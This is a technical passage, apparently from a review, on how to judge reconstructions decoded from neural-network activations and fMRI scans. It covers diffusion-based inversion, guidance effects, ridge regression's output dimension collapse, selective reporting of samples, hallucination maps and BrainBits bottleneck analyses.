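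Some of their results show how variation among samples can help diagnose a badly trained network. After one self-supervised encoder had made a single pass through its training data, its samples for a parrot included vehicles in similar colours, so its activation evidently retained the colours but little of the shape. Another encoder was trained only on crops, never on copies with altered colours. A classifier that used this encoder was 95% accurate on training photographs but about 20% accurate on new ones. The encoder's samples reproduced the colours of a guitar but not its form, which suggests that it had learned to recognise photographs by their colours.

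These comparisons used the same kind of decoder, trained on the same photographs, for each encoder, so differences between the sets of samples are unlikely to come from the prior alone. One encoder's activations may still be easier for the decoder to use than another's. Bordes and colleagues found that an RCDM trained on ordinary photographs did badly at reproducing street maps in which flat colours mark roads, cars and people. When they trained another RCDM on such maps, leaving the encoder unchanged, it reproduced them almost exactly, so the encoder had retained the information and the first decoder had failed to recover it.

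### Conditioning on a map of features

RCDM receives activations after the network has averaged them over all positions in the picture. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead uses the feature map from just before this averaging. In ResNet-50, this map is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell.

FeatInv avoids training a generator from scratch by starting from MiniSD, a small version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights it leaves unchanged. A trainable copy of parts of the generator receives the feature map, enlarged to fit, and adds corrections to the generator's internal activations. The connections for these corrections start at zero, so the generator behaves normally when training begins. The training objective is again to predict noise. MiniSD also takes a text prompt, so FeatInv uses the same vague one for every picture, asking for a high-quality,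 detailed and professional image.

Neukirch and colleagues inverted ResNet-50 and two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt (convolutional) and SwinV2 (a transformer), using 10,000 validation photographs for each. They re-encoded the reconstructions and measured the cosine similarity between the original and new feature maps, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They also counted how often the classifier's top answer for the original was among its top five for the reconstruction. Each network also had a second decoder that received only the averaged activation. The last column below gives a baseline from their appendix, in which MiniSD generated images from the category's name alone.

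| Network | Cosine similarity, feature map | Top-five match, feature map | Top-five match, averaged activation | Top-five accuracy, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 87% | 47% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 47% | 93% |

Neukirch and colleagues take the results for feature maps as evidence of very good reconstruction. The baseline makes the top-five match much less impressive, since a decoder could achieve it by learning the category and drawing a typical example. On the stricter top-one match, SwinV2's reconstructions are somewhat better separated from the baseline, at 81% against 72%, but ResNet-50's still do worse than theirs, at 63% against 68%. The pictures are more informative than these scores. Those from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resembled the originals in layout, colours and many details, which couldn't come from the category name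 alone. Those from ResNet-50 usually had the right subject and layout but matched colours and textures less well.

The poor results for averaged activations must come partly from the decoder, since these classifiers compute their category scores from the averaged activation. Using the variation among this decoder's samples to measure what averaging discards would therefore give a large overestimate. Bordes and colleagues obtained close matches from averaged activations, though mostly from self-supervised encoders.

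FeatInv can also show what one part of an activation contributes to an image. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of a ConvNeXt feature map to a quarter of its strength, then drew pictures from the original and altered maps. They used the same starting noise for both, so any difference between the two pictures came from the change in the activation. They took the median difference over five such pairs and found components that mainly affected the sky, the bird's head and breast, or the branches in photographs of indigo buntings.

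More recently, Shi and colleagues divided the inversion into stages. Their system samples an activation for a deep layer, then a compatible one for a shallow layer, and then produces the picture. It does reproduce the grey hat, but in that test the decoder starts from the shallow layer's activation, so the result doesn't show that the deep layer retained the colour.

### When samples agree for the wrong reason

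Samples can agree on something the activation doesn't contain if it is predictable from what the activation does contain. Pictures with water around the edges often have a water bird in the middle, so a decoder may keep drawing birds from an activation that contains only water. One remedy is to compare the encoder with another that cannot have the information in question. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, which studied whether self-supervised encoders memorise their training photographs. They gave an encoder a crop of one of its training photographs that showed only water, and the reconstruction showed a black swan, like the one in the rest of the photograph.

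The crop contained only water, so the information about the swan had to come from the encoder's weights. To test whether this was a lucky guess, Meehan and colleagues divided a collection of photographs into three separate sets. They trained the encoder under study on one set and a reference encoder on another, and used the third to decode both. The reference encoder had never seen the first encoder's training photographs, so anything it also revealed about them could come from ordinary associations. They tested the self-supervised method VICReg after 1,000 passes through the data. In over 15% of cases, the encoder trained on a photograph gave the right category from its background and the reference encoder did not. The reverse was true in under 5%. Meehan and colleagues conclude that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training photographs in this sense. Comparing the samples with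 those that the decoder draws without the activation can also measure how much the prior contributes.

A generator's settings can also produce agreement. Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between what the generator would draw with a prompt and without one. As *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains, this roughly amounts to sampling from a sharpened distribution, which one can write as

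p_ω(x|c) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^ω

where c is the prompt and ω is the strength of the guidance. Suppose a vivid and a dull version of a picture fit the activation equally well and are equally common, but "professional image" fits the vivid one three times better. Without extra guidance (ω = 1), 75% of samples are vivid. FeatInv used a strength of 1.75 for feature maps and 8 for averaged activations. These values would give about 87% vivid samples and odds of 6,561 to 1, respectively, even though the activation doesn't favour either version. Neukirch and colleagues did find that stronger guidance made the pictures from feature maps more saturated and distorted their shapes.

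*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) shows that strong guidance early in the drawing process steers samples away from less common kinds of picture, while strong guidance late makes their fine details more alike. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that two measures of diversity fell in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as guidance increased from 3.5 to 7.5. Bordes and colleagues used no classifier guidance, so RCDM avoids this particular loss of variety.

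Other generators lack variety because of how they are trained. Nash and colleagues compared their samples with those of an earlier system based on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. For a fully connected layer, the earlier system's samples varied much less than theirs, and less than the closest training images, even though its developers had added a reward for variety to stop it from returning the same picture every time. The developers chose the weight of this reward, so the amount of variation partly reflected their choice.

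### Re-encoding the samples

Re-encoding the generated images is most useful for confirming that differences between them reflect information missing from the activation. If an image with a red hat and one with a grey hat both produce the original activation, that activation can't determine the hat's colour, whatever prior the decoder used. If the grey-hat image produces a different activation, it is outside the preimage, and the variation is no evidence that the encoder discarded the colour.

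In practice, the match is never exact, so the auditor has to decide how large a mismatch to allow. A loose limit can hide retained information. Colour had only a small effect on AlexNet's final scores, for example, so a red hat and a grey one might both fall within the limit even though their scores differ. Auditors face the same choice when they set a distance threshold for methods that sample texts.

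A good rank doesn't guarantee a close match either, because the original can be the closest photograph to a sample that is far from all of them. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) measured distances directly, using RCDM with a ResNet-50 trained on labels. Over 200 photographs, the average squared distance between the activations of the original and the reconstruction was 277, compared with 71 between the original and the closest other real photograph. RCDM's pictures looked plausible, but most were too far from the original in activation space to count as members of the preimage. The paper didn't test self-supervised encoders, so this doesn't overturn the results for them.

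Their own decoder reduced the distance to 8.6 by repeatedly re-encoding the unfinished picture and steering it towards the target activation. A closer match did not always give a better picture. With CLIP's image encoder, one reconstruction had an activation very close to that of a grey fox but was unrecognisable as one, and another showed a wolf with its body parts wrongly connected. Shirahama and colleagues suspect that CLIP is not very sensitive to anatomy. It's also possible that the steering exploited quirks of the encoder that ordinary photographs never trigger. Re-encoding can't distinguish these explanations, because the wolf's activation would be close to the target in both cases.

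Re-encoding the samples also can't confirm that the activation retains what they agree on. If the decoder draws only yellow bananas, re-encoding them never tests a green one, so an auditor has to supply one, for instance by recolouring the original photograph and encoding it. If the activation stays the same, it doesn't retain that colour difference, even if every sample shows a yellow banana.

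## Reconstructing seen images from brain scans

In 2023, reconstructions of pictures that people had viewed in a brain scanner began to look like photographs, often with the right subject in roughly the right place. Researchers represent each fMRI scan as a list of numbers, one for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They train a model to turn scans into pictures, using some of the scan-picture pairs, and test it on the rest. Because they know what the volunteer saw, they can compare every reconstruction with the original.

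Shirakawa and colleagues reran three methods and tested their translators, latent features and generators separately to find out where the details in the reconstructed images come from.

### Three reconstruction methods

The oldest of the three is iCNN, by Shen and colleagues (2019). The others are a method by Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) and Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023).

| Method | Translator | Latent features | Generator |
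|---|---|---|---|
| iCNN | Linear regression that selects voxels separately for each feature | Activations of VGG19, an image classifier | Search for a picture with matching VGG19 activations, helped by a pretrained image generator |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | Ridge regression | A compressed version of the picture, and CLIP features of its captions | Stable Diffusion |
| Brain-Diffuser | Ridge regression, fitted separately for each type of feature | A compressed version of the picture, CLIP features of the picture, and CLIP features of its captions | Versatile Diffusion, another diffusion model |

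iCNN works much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, except that the translator has to predict the target activations from a scan.

The two newer methods draw a picture in two steps. The compressed version gives a rough first image, and a diffusion model then redraws it, guided by the CLIP features. CLIP encodes both text and pictures, and it gives a photograph and its caption similar features. Each training picture comes with five captions written by people, and the translator learns to predict the average of the captions' features. For a test picture, it predicts these features from the scan alone. Shirakawa and colleagues call both methods "text-guided".

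### Moving to unfamiliar categories

Both text-guided methods were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight volunteers each viewed up to 10,000 photographs three times. *Brain decoding* (2023) follows Brain-Diffuser's procedure, training on the 9,000 photographs unique to each volunteer and testing on the 1,000 that all of them saw. When Shirakawa and colleagues reran the methods on NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content of the photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto's method got the general subject right, and iCNN reproduced the main shapes.

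Shirakawa and colleagues then tried Deeprecon, a dataset Shen and colleagues had collected for iCNN. It has 1,200 photographs for training, and 50 photographs and 40 artificial images for testing (*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations*, 2025). The test photographs come from categories absent from the training set, and the artificial images include simple geometric shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid online workers to write five for each training photograph.

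The text-guided methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less than they had on NSD. Even when the original was a simple shape, the methods produced a realistic image that looked nothing like it. iCNN's reconstructions were faithful on both datasets.

The smaller amount of data, as well as the new categories, could explain this. Deeprecon has about 8,000 scans per volunteer, compared with 30,000 in NSD, and the text-guided methods may need more. The comparison also favours iCNN because its developers designed it on Deeprecon. Two of them, Kamitani and Majima, also co-wrote the critique.

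### Forty kinds of photograph

A second experiment avoids these problems by staying within NSD. Shirakawa and colleagues first plotted the caption features of NSD's pictures on a flat map that places similar ones close together. They saw about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe with one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test pictures fell into largely the same clusters. They judged the number of clusters by eye, but a separate measure of visual similarity also matched test pictures with training pictures that had much the same content and layout.

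They then removed one cluster at a time, such as skiing, from the training data and had the translator predict the CLIP features of pictures from that cluster. They counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the average features of the removed cluster than to those of any other. The control training set was equally small but could still include the cluster. Removing the cluster greatly reduced accuracy in every case, often to 0%, and the predictions moved towards other clusters. Since the scanner, volunteer and amount of data stayed the same, this is better evidence than the Deeprecon comparison that the translator mainly chooses among kinds of scene in its training data.

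A common score failed to reveal the problem. In pairwise identification, a prediction wins if it is closer to the true picture than to another test picture, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on this test often stayed above chance even when the translator had never seen the cluster. Shirakawa and colleagues explain how easily the score rises. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and a decoder can distinguish pictures from different categories with probability q but can only guess within a category. Its accuracy is then

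Acc = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

If the decoder always recognizes the category (q = 1), this gives 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40. A decoder can therefore get a nearly perfect score without recovering anything specific to the individual picture.

A harder test is to identify the exact picture. For each NSD test picture, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the predicted features with the true features of that picture and of all 8,859 training pictures. With Brain-Diffuser's CLIP features, the right picture was almost never the best match among the 8,860 candidates. Identification was moderately accurate with iCNN's VGG19 features from intermediate layers.

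The scans reveal more than a picture's category. *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023) introduced MindEye, a decoder that also predicts CLIP features but uses a more flexible, nonlinear translator. For one volunteer, it picked the exact picture out of 982 NSD test pictures 93.2% of the time, even though the candidates included over a dozen zebras. A decoder that could identify only which of 40 equal clusters a picture belonged to would have to guess among about 25 pictures, and would be right about 4% of the time. MindEye's test was easier in one respect, since the candidates didn't include the training pictures, many of which are close to the test pictures. Even so, its success shows that NSD scans contain a lot of information about individual pictures, much of which Brain-Diffuser's translator probably failed to extract.

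### Why ridge regression stays close to its training data

Shirakawa and colleagues trace part of the failure to a property of ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Let X be a table with one training scan per row, and Y a table with the latent features of the corresponding pictures. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

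W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. For a new scan x, the predicted features are

ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀ [X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x] = Yᵀm = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The expression in square brackets, m, is a list of N numbers, one for each training picture, and yᵢ is the list of features of training picture i. The new scan affects only m. Whatever the volunteer saw, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training pictures' features, so it always lies in their span, the set of all such sums. Shirakawa and colleagues call this restriction "output dimension collapse".

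For example, suppose there are only two latent features, yellowness and length. The training pictures show yellow bananas, with features (1, 1), and round red apples, with features (0, 0). Every weighted sum of these has two equal numbers. A green banana should be (0, 1), but the closest prediction available is (0.5, 0.5), even if the scan records colour and shape perfectly. A generator trained on photographs could still turn (0.5, 0.5) into a realistic fruit, with nothing to show that the translator had failed.

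The span is usually much larger than in this example. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out that it restricts the predictions only when there are fewer training pictures than latent features. With more pictures, the penalty on large weights has a similar but softer effect. It concentrates the predictions on the main differences between training pictures, so they tend to stay near any clusters those pictures form.

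Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, measured how much this matters on Deeprecon's unfamiliar categories. Let y be the true features of a test picture and y* the closest point to them within the span. The error then splits into two parts:

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − y*‖² + ‖y* − y‖²

The second part of the error depends only on the pictures, so one can calculate it without brain data, and better scans can't reduce it. Otsuka and colleagues replaced iCNN's translator with ordinary ridge regression and trained it on all 1,200 pictures to predict roughly a million VGG19 features. The second part made up 70% of the error for photographs and 40% for artificial images. Pictures generated from y* were about as blurred as those generated from the scans.

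iCNN's original translator can escape the span because it selects different voxels for different features. The weights in m then differ from one feature to the next, and the features can combine in ways that no weighted sum of training pictures allows. However, when Otsuka and colleagues compared the two kinds of translator on Deeprecon, selecting voxels reduced the error only modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. They attribute much of the remaining error to noise, since scans of the same volunteer looking at the same picture vary a great deal. So a better regression method alone will probably not solve the problem.

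More varied training data might help more. Shirakawa and colleagues simulated brain data by passing clustered features through a random linear map and adding noise. They varied the number of clusters while keeping the number of training examples at 500,000. Ridge regression never identified examples from a new cluster when it was trained on few clusters, but with enough clusters it identified them as well as examples from familiar ones. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, which is encouraging because filling the whole feature space with examples would take exponentially more. However, the simulation favoured the translator, since real brain responses may not be a linear function of the latent features.

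### Giving the generator the correct features

Even with a perfect translator, reconstruction fails if the generator can't turn the right features into the right picture. Shirakawa and colleagues tested the generator with a recovery check, which skips the brain data and uses the true latent features of the original image. iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals, while those from the text-guided methods had similar content but looked visibly different.

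Brain-Diffuser's compressed features alone produced an image very close to the original. The differences appeared in the images that the diffusion model generated from the CLIP features, so this final step can replace correct details with plausible but invented ones.

Whether a method passes the check also depends on its prior. Shirakawa and colleagues could recover pictures reasonably well from layers up to about the 11th of VGG19's 19 when they searched over pixels. Using an untrained network as the prior extended this to the 13th layer, and using a generator trained on photographs extended it to the 15th.

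### Keeping the best of five

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each scan and displayed the one most similar to the original, which made the displayed pictures look better than a typical reconstruction. This selection didn't affect their numerical evaluation in the same way, because they averaged similarity over all five pictures.

Shirakawa and colleagues repeated the selection with scans that contained no information about the pictures. They shuffled each voxel's values separately across the test scans, so each artificial scan mixed responses to many pictures. They first took the features that determine the rough first image from the shuffled scans and the caption features from the real scans. Then they took both from shuffled scans. In both cases, they found convincing matches by generating five pictures and keeping the best. With both sets of features shuffled, any resemblance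 to a particular original had to come from chance and the selection.

They show example pictures rather than a success rate, and the examples are unlikely to be typical. If each of the five pictures fell at random into one of 40 equally common clusters, at least one would land in the right cluster only about 12% of the time (1 − (39/40)⁵ ≈ 0.12). The experiment does show that a few impressive examples are weak evidence when someone picked them by comparing them with the answer. The BrainBits benchmark measures more systematically how much of the brain data such methods use.

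Brain-Diffuser's original results did not involve this selection. In a later report, its developers generated five pictures and showed three chosen at random, which Shirakawa and colleagues consider fairer.

### Scoring pictures with the features used to make them

A dispute about mental imagery also concerns selection and scoring. Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima (2024) adapted iCNN and used Deeprecon scans to reconstruct pictures that volunteers were only imagining. They added CLIP features as a second target and a step intended to sample pictures from the posterior. They reported that pairwise identification accuracy for imagined photographs rose from 50.4% with their version of iCNN to 75.6% with the new method.

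Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reran the published code. They point out that the original study scored its pictures with the same features it had used to make them. To show the effect, they generated pictures from the decoded CLIP features alone. These pictures looked very different from the targets, yet pairwise identification was still about 75% accurate when they compared CLIP features, though it fell to near chance when they compared pixels.

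Kamitani and Shirakawa treat this circularity as a form of leakage, but the 75% score still suggests that the scans contain some information about what the volunteer was imagining. The target picture isn't used to make the reconstruction, so a decoder given random scans should score about 50%, even on CLIP features. The 75% doesn't show that the reconstruction looks like the target, which is what most readers would take "75% accuracy" to mean.

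A low pixel score is not decisive either. Zhang and colleagues list an identification accuracy of 52% by pixel correlation and 83% by human judgement for iCNN's original reconstructions of imagined shapes. An imagined shape could be recognisable but slightly displaced, so its pixels would match poorly. It is therefore important to look at a representative set of reconstructions as well as the scores.

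The reanalysis is more damaging here. The original study's main figures showed reconstructions for only one volunteer, and those for the others, in the supplement, were noticeably worse. When Shirakawa and colleagues ran the code on target images that weren't in the original paper, the results were worse even for that volunteer. Repeated runs on the same scan gave visibly different pictures, and none consistently matched the quality of the published examples. This would be expected if someone had chosen the best runs, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

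The new components also seemed to contribute little. Removing the sampling step, the CLIP features or both made no consistent difference on measures that the method hadn't optimised. The sampling step began only after 1,000 steps of ordinary optimisation and then changed pixel values by an average of about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The method therefore explored very little of the posterior, and its output was in effect a single best match. Other random steps in the code, such as cropping, can also make runs differ, so variation between runs doesn't reliably show what the scan leaves undetermined.

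The reanalysis is not independent of the earlier critique, since Shirakawa, Nagano, Tanaka and Kamitani co-wrote both. Majima co-wrote the earlier critique and the original study being reanalyzed. Koide-Majima and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. However, other groups can check the reanalysis because it relies mostly on the original study's released code and data.

### From seen pictures to imagined ones

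NSD-Imagery, a benchmark developed by Kneeland and colleagues, provides evidence from outside this group. They scanned the NSD volunteers while they looked at a small set of shapes and scenes, and again while they imagined them from memory. They then applied decoders trained on ordinary NSD scans to both sets of scans. Human raters chose which of two reconstructions better matched the target image, one made from the right scan and the other made by the same decoder from a different brain pattern. The same generator produced both pictures, so realism alone can't explain a score above 50%.

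In their review, Zhang and colleagues compiled the results of this test from two reports. The table also includes MindEye2, the successor to MindEye, and MIRAGE, a 2026 method designed for imagery.

| Method | Seen pictures | Imagined pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| MindEye | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% |
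| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.6% | 52.9% |

The scores for imagined pictures also include cases where volunteers imagined their own picture for a word, and raters compared the reconstruction with that word. Neither score for Takagi and Nishimoto's method differs significantly from chance.

Brain-Diffuser does much better here than its Deeprecon results might suggest. On seen pictures, it scored 88% for complex scenes and 72% for simple shapes, while iCNN scored 73% and 76%. This partly supports the critique, because five of the six complex scenes came from NSD and were similar to the training data, which helps a method that relies on familiar categories. But the shapes were unlike the training photographs, and Brain-Diffuser still scored well above chance on them, so it must recover something about unfamiliar pictures too.

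Methods with powerful generators do not always do worse on visual detail. For seen pictures, MIRAGE had almost the same pixel correlation as iCNN (0.221 against 0.224) and was much better at identifying pictures by CLIP features (about 67% against 49%). Both pixel correlations are low, so neither method comes close to copying the original.

Performance on seen pictures did not reliably predict performance on imagined ones. MindEye2 lost 26 percentage points, while MIRAGE and Brain-Diffuser each lost about 6. Both MIRAGE and Brain-Diffuser use ridge regression, the same kind of translator that suffers from output dimension collapse. Kneeland and colleagues found more generally that simple linear decoders transferred better than complex ones, perhaps because they may be less closely fitted to brain responses specific to viewing. Zhang and colleagues caution that the comparison combines two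 reports and isn't a single controlled experiment.

Reconstructions of imagined pictures are also hard to evaluate because nobody can see what the volunteer imagined. Researchers compare the reconstruction with the picture the volunteer memorised, so a good decoder will score badly if the volunteer remembers the picture poorly. In all the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, whenever researchers scored an imagery reconstruction against an image, the volunteer was recalling a picture seen before. None of the studies used this kind of scoring to test whether a decoder can reconstruct something a person has newly invented.

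Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much a decoder's score depends on the scan by substituting a scan from another trial and calculating how far the score drops. The drop depends on which scan is substituted. Suppose a decoder scores 90% with the right scan, 50% with a scan from a different category and 88% with a scan of a different picture from the same category. Nearly all of its success then comes from recognising the category, and only two percentage points depend on the particular picture. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet validated this measure on independent data.

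They also checked ten decoding studies against a list of suggested reporting standards. One study fully reported a control of this kind and five partly reported one. None reported a recovery check or an analysis of how similar the training and test pictures were, although researchers could still do both with existing data. The best imagery results come from studies that use cooperative volunteers, average repeated scans and choose between only two options. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends.

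## Measuring how much the prior contributes

When a measurement depends linearly on an image, one can calculate exactly which part of the image the measurement determines and which part the prior must supply. Brain scans and most network layers don't allow this calculation. For brain scans, researchers have instead limited how much of the signal reaches the decoder and checked how much worse the reconstructions become.

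### What a linear measurement leaves open

A linear measurement multiplies the pixel values x by a fixed table of weights A, giving h = Ax. For example, if a picture has two pixels, (8, 2), and the instrument records only their sum, then h = 10. Moving brightness from one pixel to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so (5, 5), (4, 6) and (10, 0) all fit the measurement equally well.

Any picture splits into a part that the measurement determines and a part that it can't see:

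x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

Here I is the identity matrix and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. A⁺ turns a measurement into the picture that would produce it with the smallest sum of squared pixel values. In the example, it divides the measured sum equally between the pixels, so (8, 2) = (5, 5) + (3, −3). The instrument would record the second part as 3 − 3 = 0.

The prior supplies everything a reconstruction contains in this second part, but that content may still be correct. If the left pixel was four times as bright as the right one in every training picture, a trained decoder will turn a sum of 10 into (8, 2), taking the overall brightness from the sum and the ratio from the training data. An unusual picture can break this pattern, as with shape and colour in the fruit basket.

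### Hallucination maps

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to locate errors in medical images reconstructed from incomplete measurements. It defines two maps, each with one value per pixel. The measurement-space map is the determined part of the reconstruction minus A⁺h, the picture computed from the measurement alone. The null-space map is the undetermined part of the reconstruction minus the undetermined part of the true picture.

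Suppose a decoder returns (5, 7) for the two-pixel picture. The determined part is (6, 6), so the measurement-space map is (6, 6) − (5, 5) = (1, 1). The reconstruction is too bright, which anyone can check by comparing its sum, 12, with the recorded 10. The undetermined part is (−1, 1), so the null-space map is (−1, 1) − (3, −3) = (−4, 4). The decoder made the wrong pixel brighter, but detecting this requires the true picture. The two maps add up to the ordinary error, (−3, 5).

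The null-space map leaves out any pixel where the undetermined part of the reconstruction is zero. The method added nothing to the undetermined part of (5, 5), so by this definition the reconstruction contains no hallucination, even though both its pixels are off by 3.

Noise complicates the split between what the measurements determine and what they leave undetermined. If an instrument records the difference between two pixels at a hundredth of its size, a recording error of 0.1 becomes an error of 10 in the estimated difference. Bhadra and colleagues therefore let users count such weakly measured directions as undetermined too.

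They tested the maps on simulated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which records an image as a set of spatial frequencies. To imitate a faster scan, they kept only a third of the lines of frequencies. They compared a neural network trained on 2,500 adult brain images with two methods that need no training images, total variation and the untrained-network prior. They scored each method within the regions that its own null-space map flagged, using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. On new adult images, the trained network had a median of 0.84, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the others. On images of children with epilepsy, taken on different scanners, the network scored 0.75 and the others 0.73 and 0.76. The network's learned prior no longer helped much on these images, and the network sometimes added false structures that the other two methods did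 not.

The maps can also show that an error did not come from the prior. In one adult image, all three methods produced the same false structure, which appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. The false structure came from a distortion that the researchers had added to the simulated measurements.

A hospital can't compute a null-space map for a real patient because it doesn't have the true image. An auditor who chooses a network's inputs has the true input, but most network layers aren't linear, which is a different obstacle.

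### Measurements that are not linear

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, replace the undetermined part with a preimage restricted to realistic images, which is the set of all realistic images that fit a given measurement, allowing for noise. If two images in the set are a distance D apart, any single image a decoder returns must be at least D/2 from one of them. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that if a decoder's images are realistic and fit the measurement, it can't insert a false detail larger than the greatest distance between two images in any of these sets.

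Estimating these distances requires a representative collection of realistic images, but not the true image. Gaps in the collection can make the distances look smaller than they are.

Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, propose a faster check for large astronomical surveys. For each pixel, they use Fisher information to measure how sharply the likelihood and the prior respond to a small change in the pixel's value. If the prior responds more sharply, they flag the pixel as dominated by the prior.

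They compute only the diagonal of each Fisher information matrix, so the check treats pixels one at a time. This can miss an ambiguity between pixels. For an instrument that records the sum of two pixels with noise variance σ², the likelihood's matrix is

(1/σ²) × [1 1; 1 1]

Both diagonal entries are 1/σ², which is large when the noise is small. Each pixel therefore seems well measured, even though the measurement contains no information about the difference between the two pixels.

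### Passing a brain scan through a bottleneck

For brain scans, nobody knows A or any nonlinear equivalent precisely enough to calculate the undetermined part. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much of the scan a decoder needs. They worry that a better generator can improve reconstructions without extracting anything more from the brain. *RAG-Audio* (2026) describes the same problem in reconstructing sounds from brain scans and reports that it gets worse as generators get stronger.

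BrainBits inserts a bottleneck between the scan and the rest of the decoder. If v is the list of voxel values, the bottleneck computes

z = Bv

where B is a table of weights with L rows, so z contains only L numbers. A second map predicts the latent features from z, and the generator draws the picture as usual. Both maps learn together, so B can keep whichever combinations of voxels best predict the latent features. Mayo and colleagues repeat the training for several values of L and plot the quality of the reconstructions against L. Without retraining, a narrow bottleneck might do badly merely because the rest of the decoder expected a different input.

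They add two reference levels to the plot. For the floor, they replace the scans with random numbers and repeat the training and the reconstruction. Random numbers can't help predict the features, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is the same average every time, and the pictures reflect only what the decoder learned about pictures in general. For the ceiling, they give the generator the true latent features, as in the recovery check.

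### Results for Brain-Diffuser

Mayo and colleagues applied this to Brain-Diffuser, which uses about 14,000 voxels from the visual areas. The last column shows how much of the full decoder's performance remained with a bottleneck of 50 numbers. DreamSim is a similarity measure designed to match human judgement. Higher is better in every row.

| Score | Floor | Ceiling | Share of full performance at L = 50 |
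|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The performance of Takagi and Nishimoto's method levelled off similarly. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) offers some independent support. Its method translates scans between volunteers through a shared list of numbers, and reconstructions from 32 numbers scored only slightly worse than those from 512.

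The percentages are easy to misread when random input already scores high. If the full decoder has a CLIP similarity of 0.70 and the bottleneck version has 0.665, the bottleneck version keeps 95% of the score, but random input would already get 0.48, or 69%. Measured as improvement over that floor, the bottleneck version keeps 0.185 out of 0.22, or 84%. The 100% for SSIM is weak evidence because even perfect latent features raise SSIM only from 0.15 to 0.30, which leaves little room for the score to fall when the bottleneck loses information.

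Mayo and colleagues also examined which image features pass through the bottleneck. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could be predicted from narrow bottlenecks, and widening them improved these predictions little. The category of the largest object kept getting easier to predict as the bottleneck widened. The weights in B concentrated on the early visual cortex at every width, although later visual areas should represent objects in a more accessible form. Brain-Diffuser may therefore be missing useful signal in those areas.

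### Dimensions are not bits

Despite the method's name, its curves show the bottleneck's width in dimensions, not bits. Fifty 32-bit numbers can store 1,600 bits, but about 16 bits are enough to give each of NSD's roughly 73,000 pictures its own label. A bottleneck one number wide could therefore, in principle, identify every picture in the dataset.

Noise makes the real amount much smaller, but the curves don't show by how much. Mayo and colleagues estimated an effective dimension by counting the principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to account for 95% of the variance in z. For a bottleneck of 50, this was about 16. If each component is Gaussian, a standard formula limits the information it carries to

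½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

where S is the variance of the signal and N that of the noise. Sixteen components carry at most 8 bits if signal and noise are equally strong, and about 53 bits if the signal has 100 times the variance. Eight bits can distinguish 256 pictures, and 53 bits can distinguish about 9 quadrillion. The effective dimension is 16 in both cases.

A short list of numbers can hold a lot of information. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could store about 1,931 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. The study stored up to 1,568 tokens in one vector by adjusting it until a fixed language model reproduced a chosen text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that the fixed model limits how much can be recovered. These vectors are tuned to one text at a time, so a bottleneck trained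 on noisy scans will hold far less.

The scans themselves had an average effective dimension of 2,257. That count includes noise, which also varies in many directions, so it doesn't show that Brain-Diffuser ignores more than 99% of the useful signal.

A curve may flatten at 50 dimensions because the scans contain nothing more about the picture, because the translator fails to extract the remaining information, or because the generator or the score cannot show any improvement. MindEye's success at identifying individual NSD pictures makes the first explanation unlikely, and the ceiling helps to test the last.

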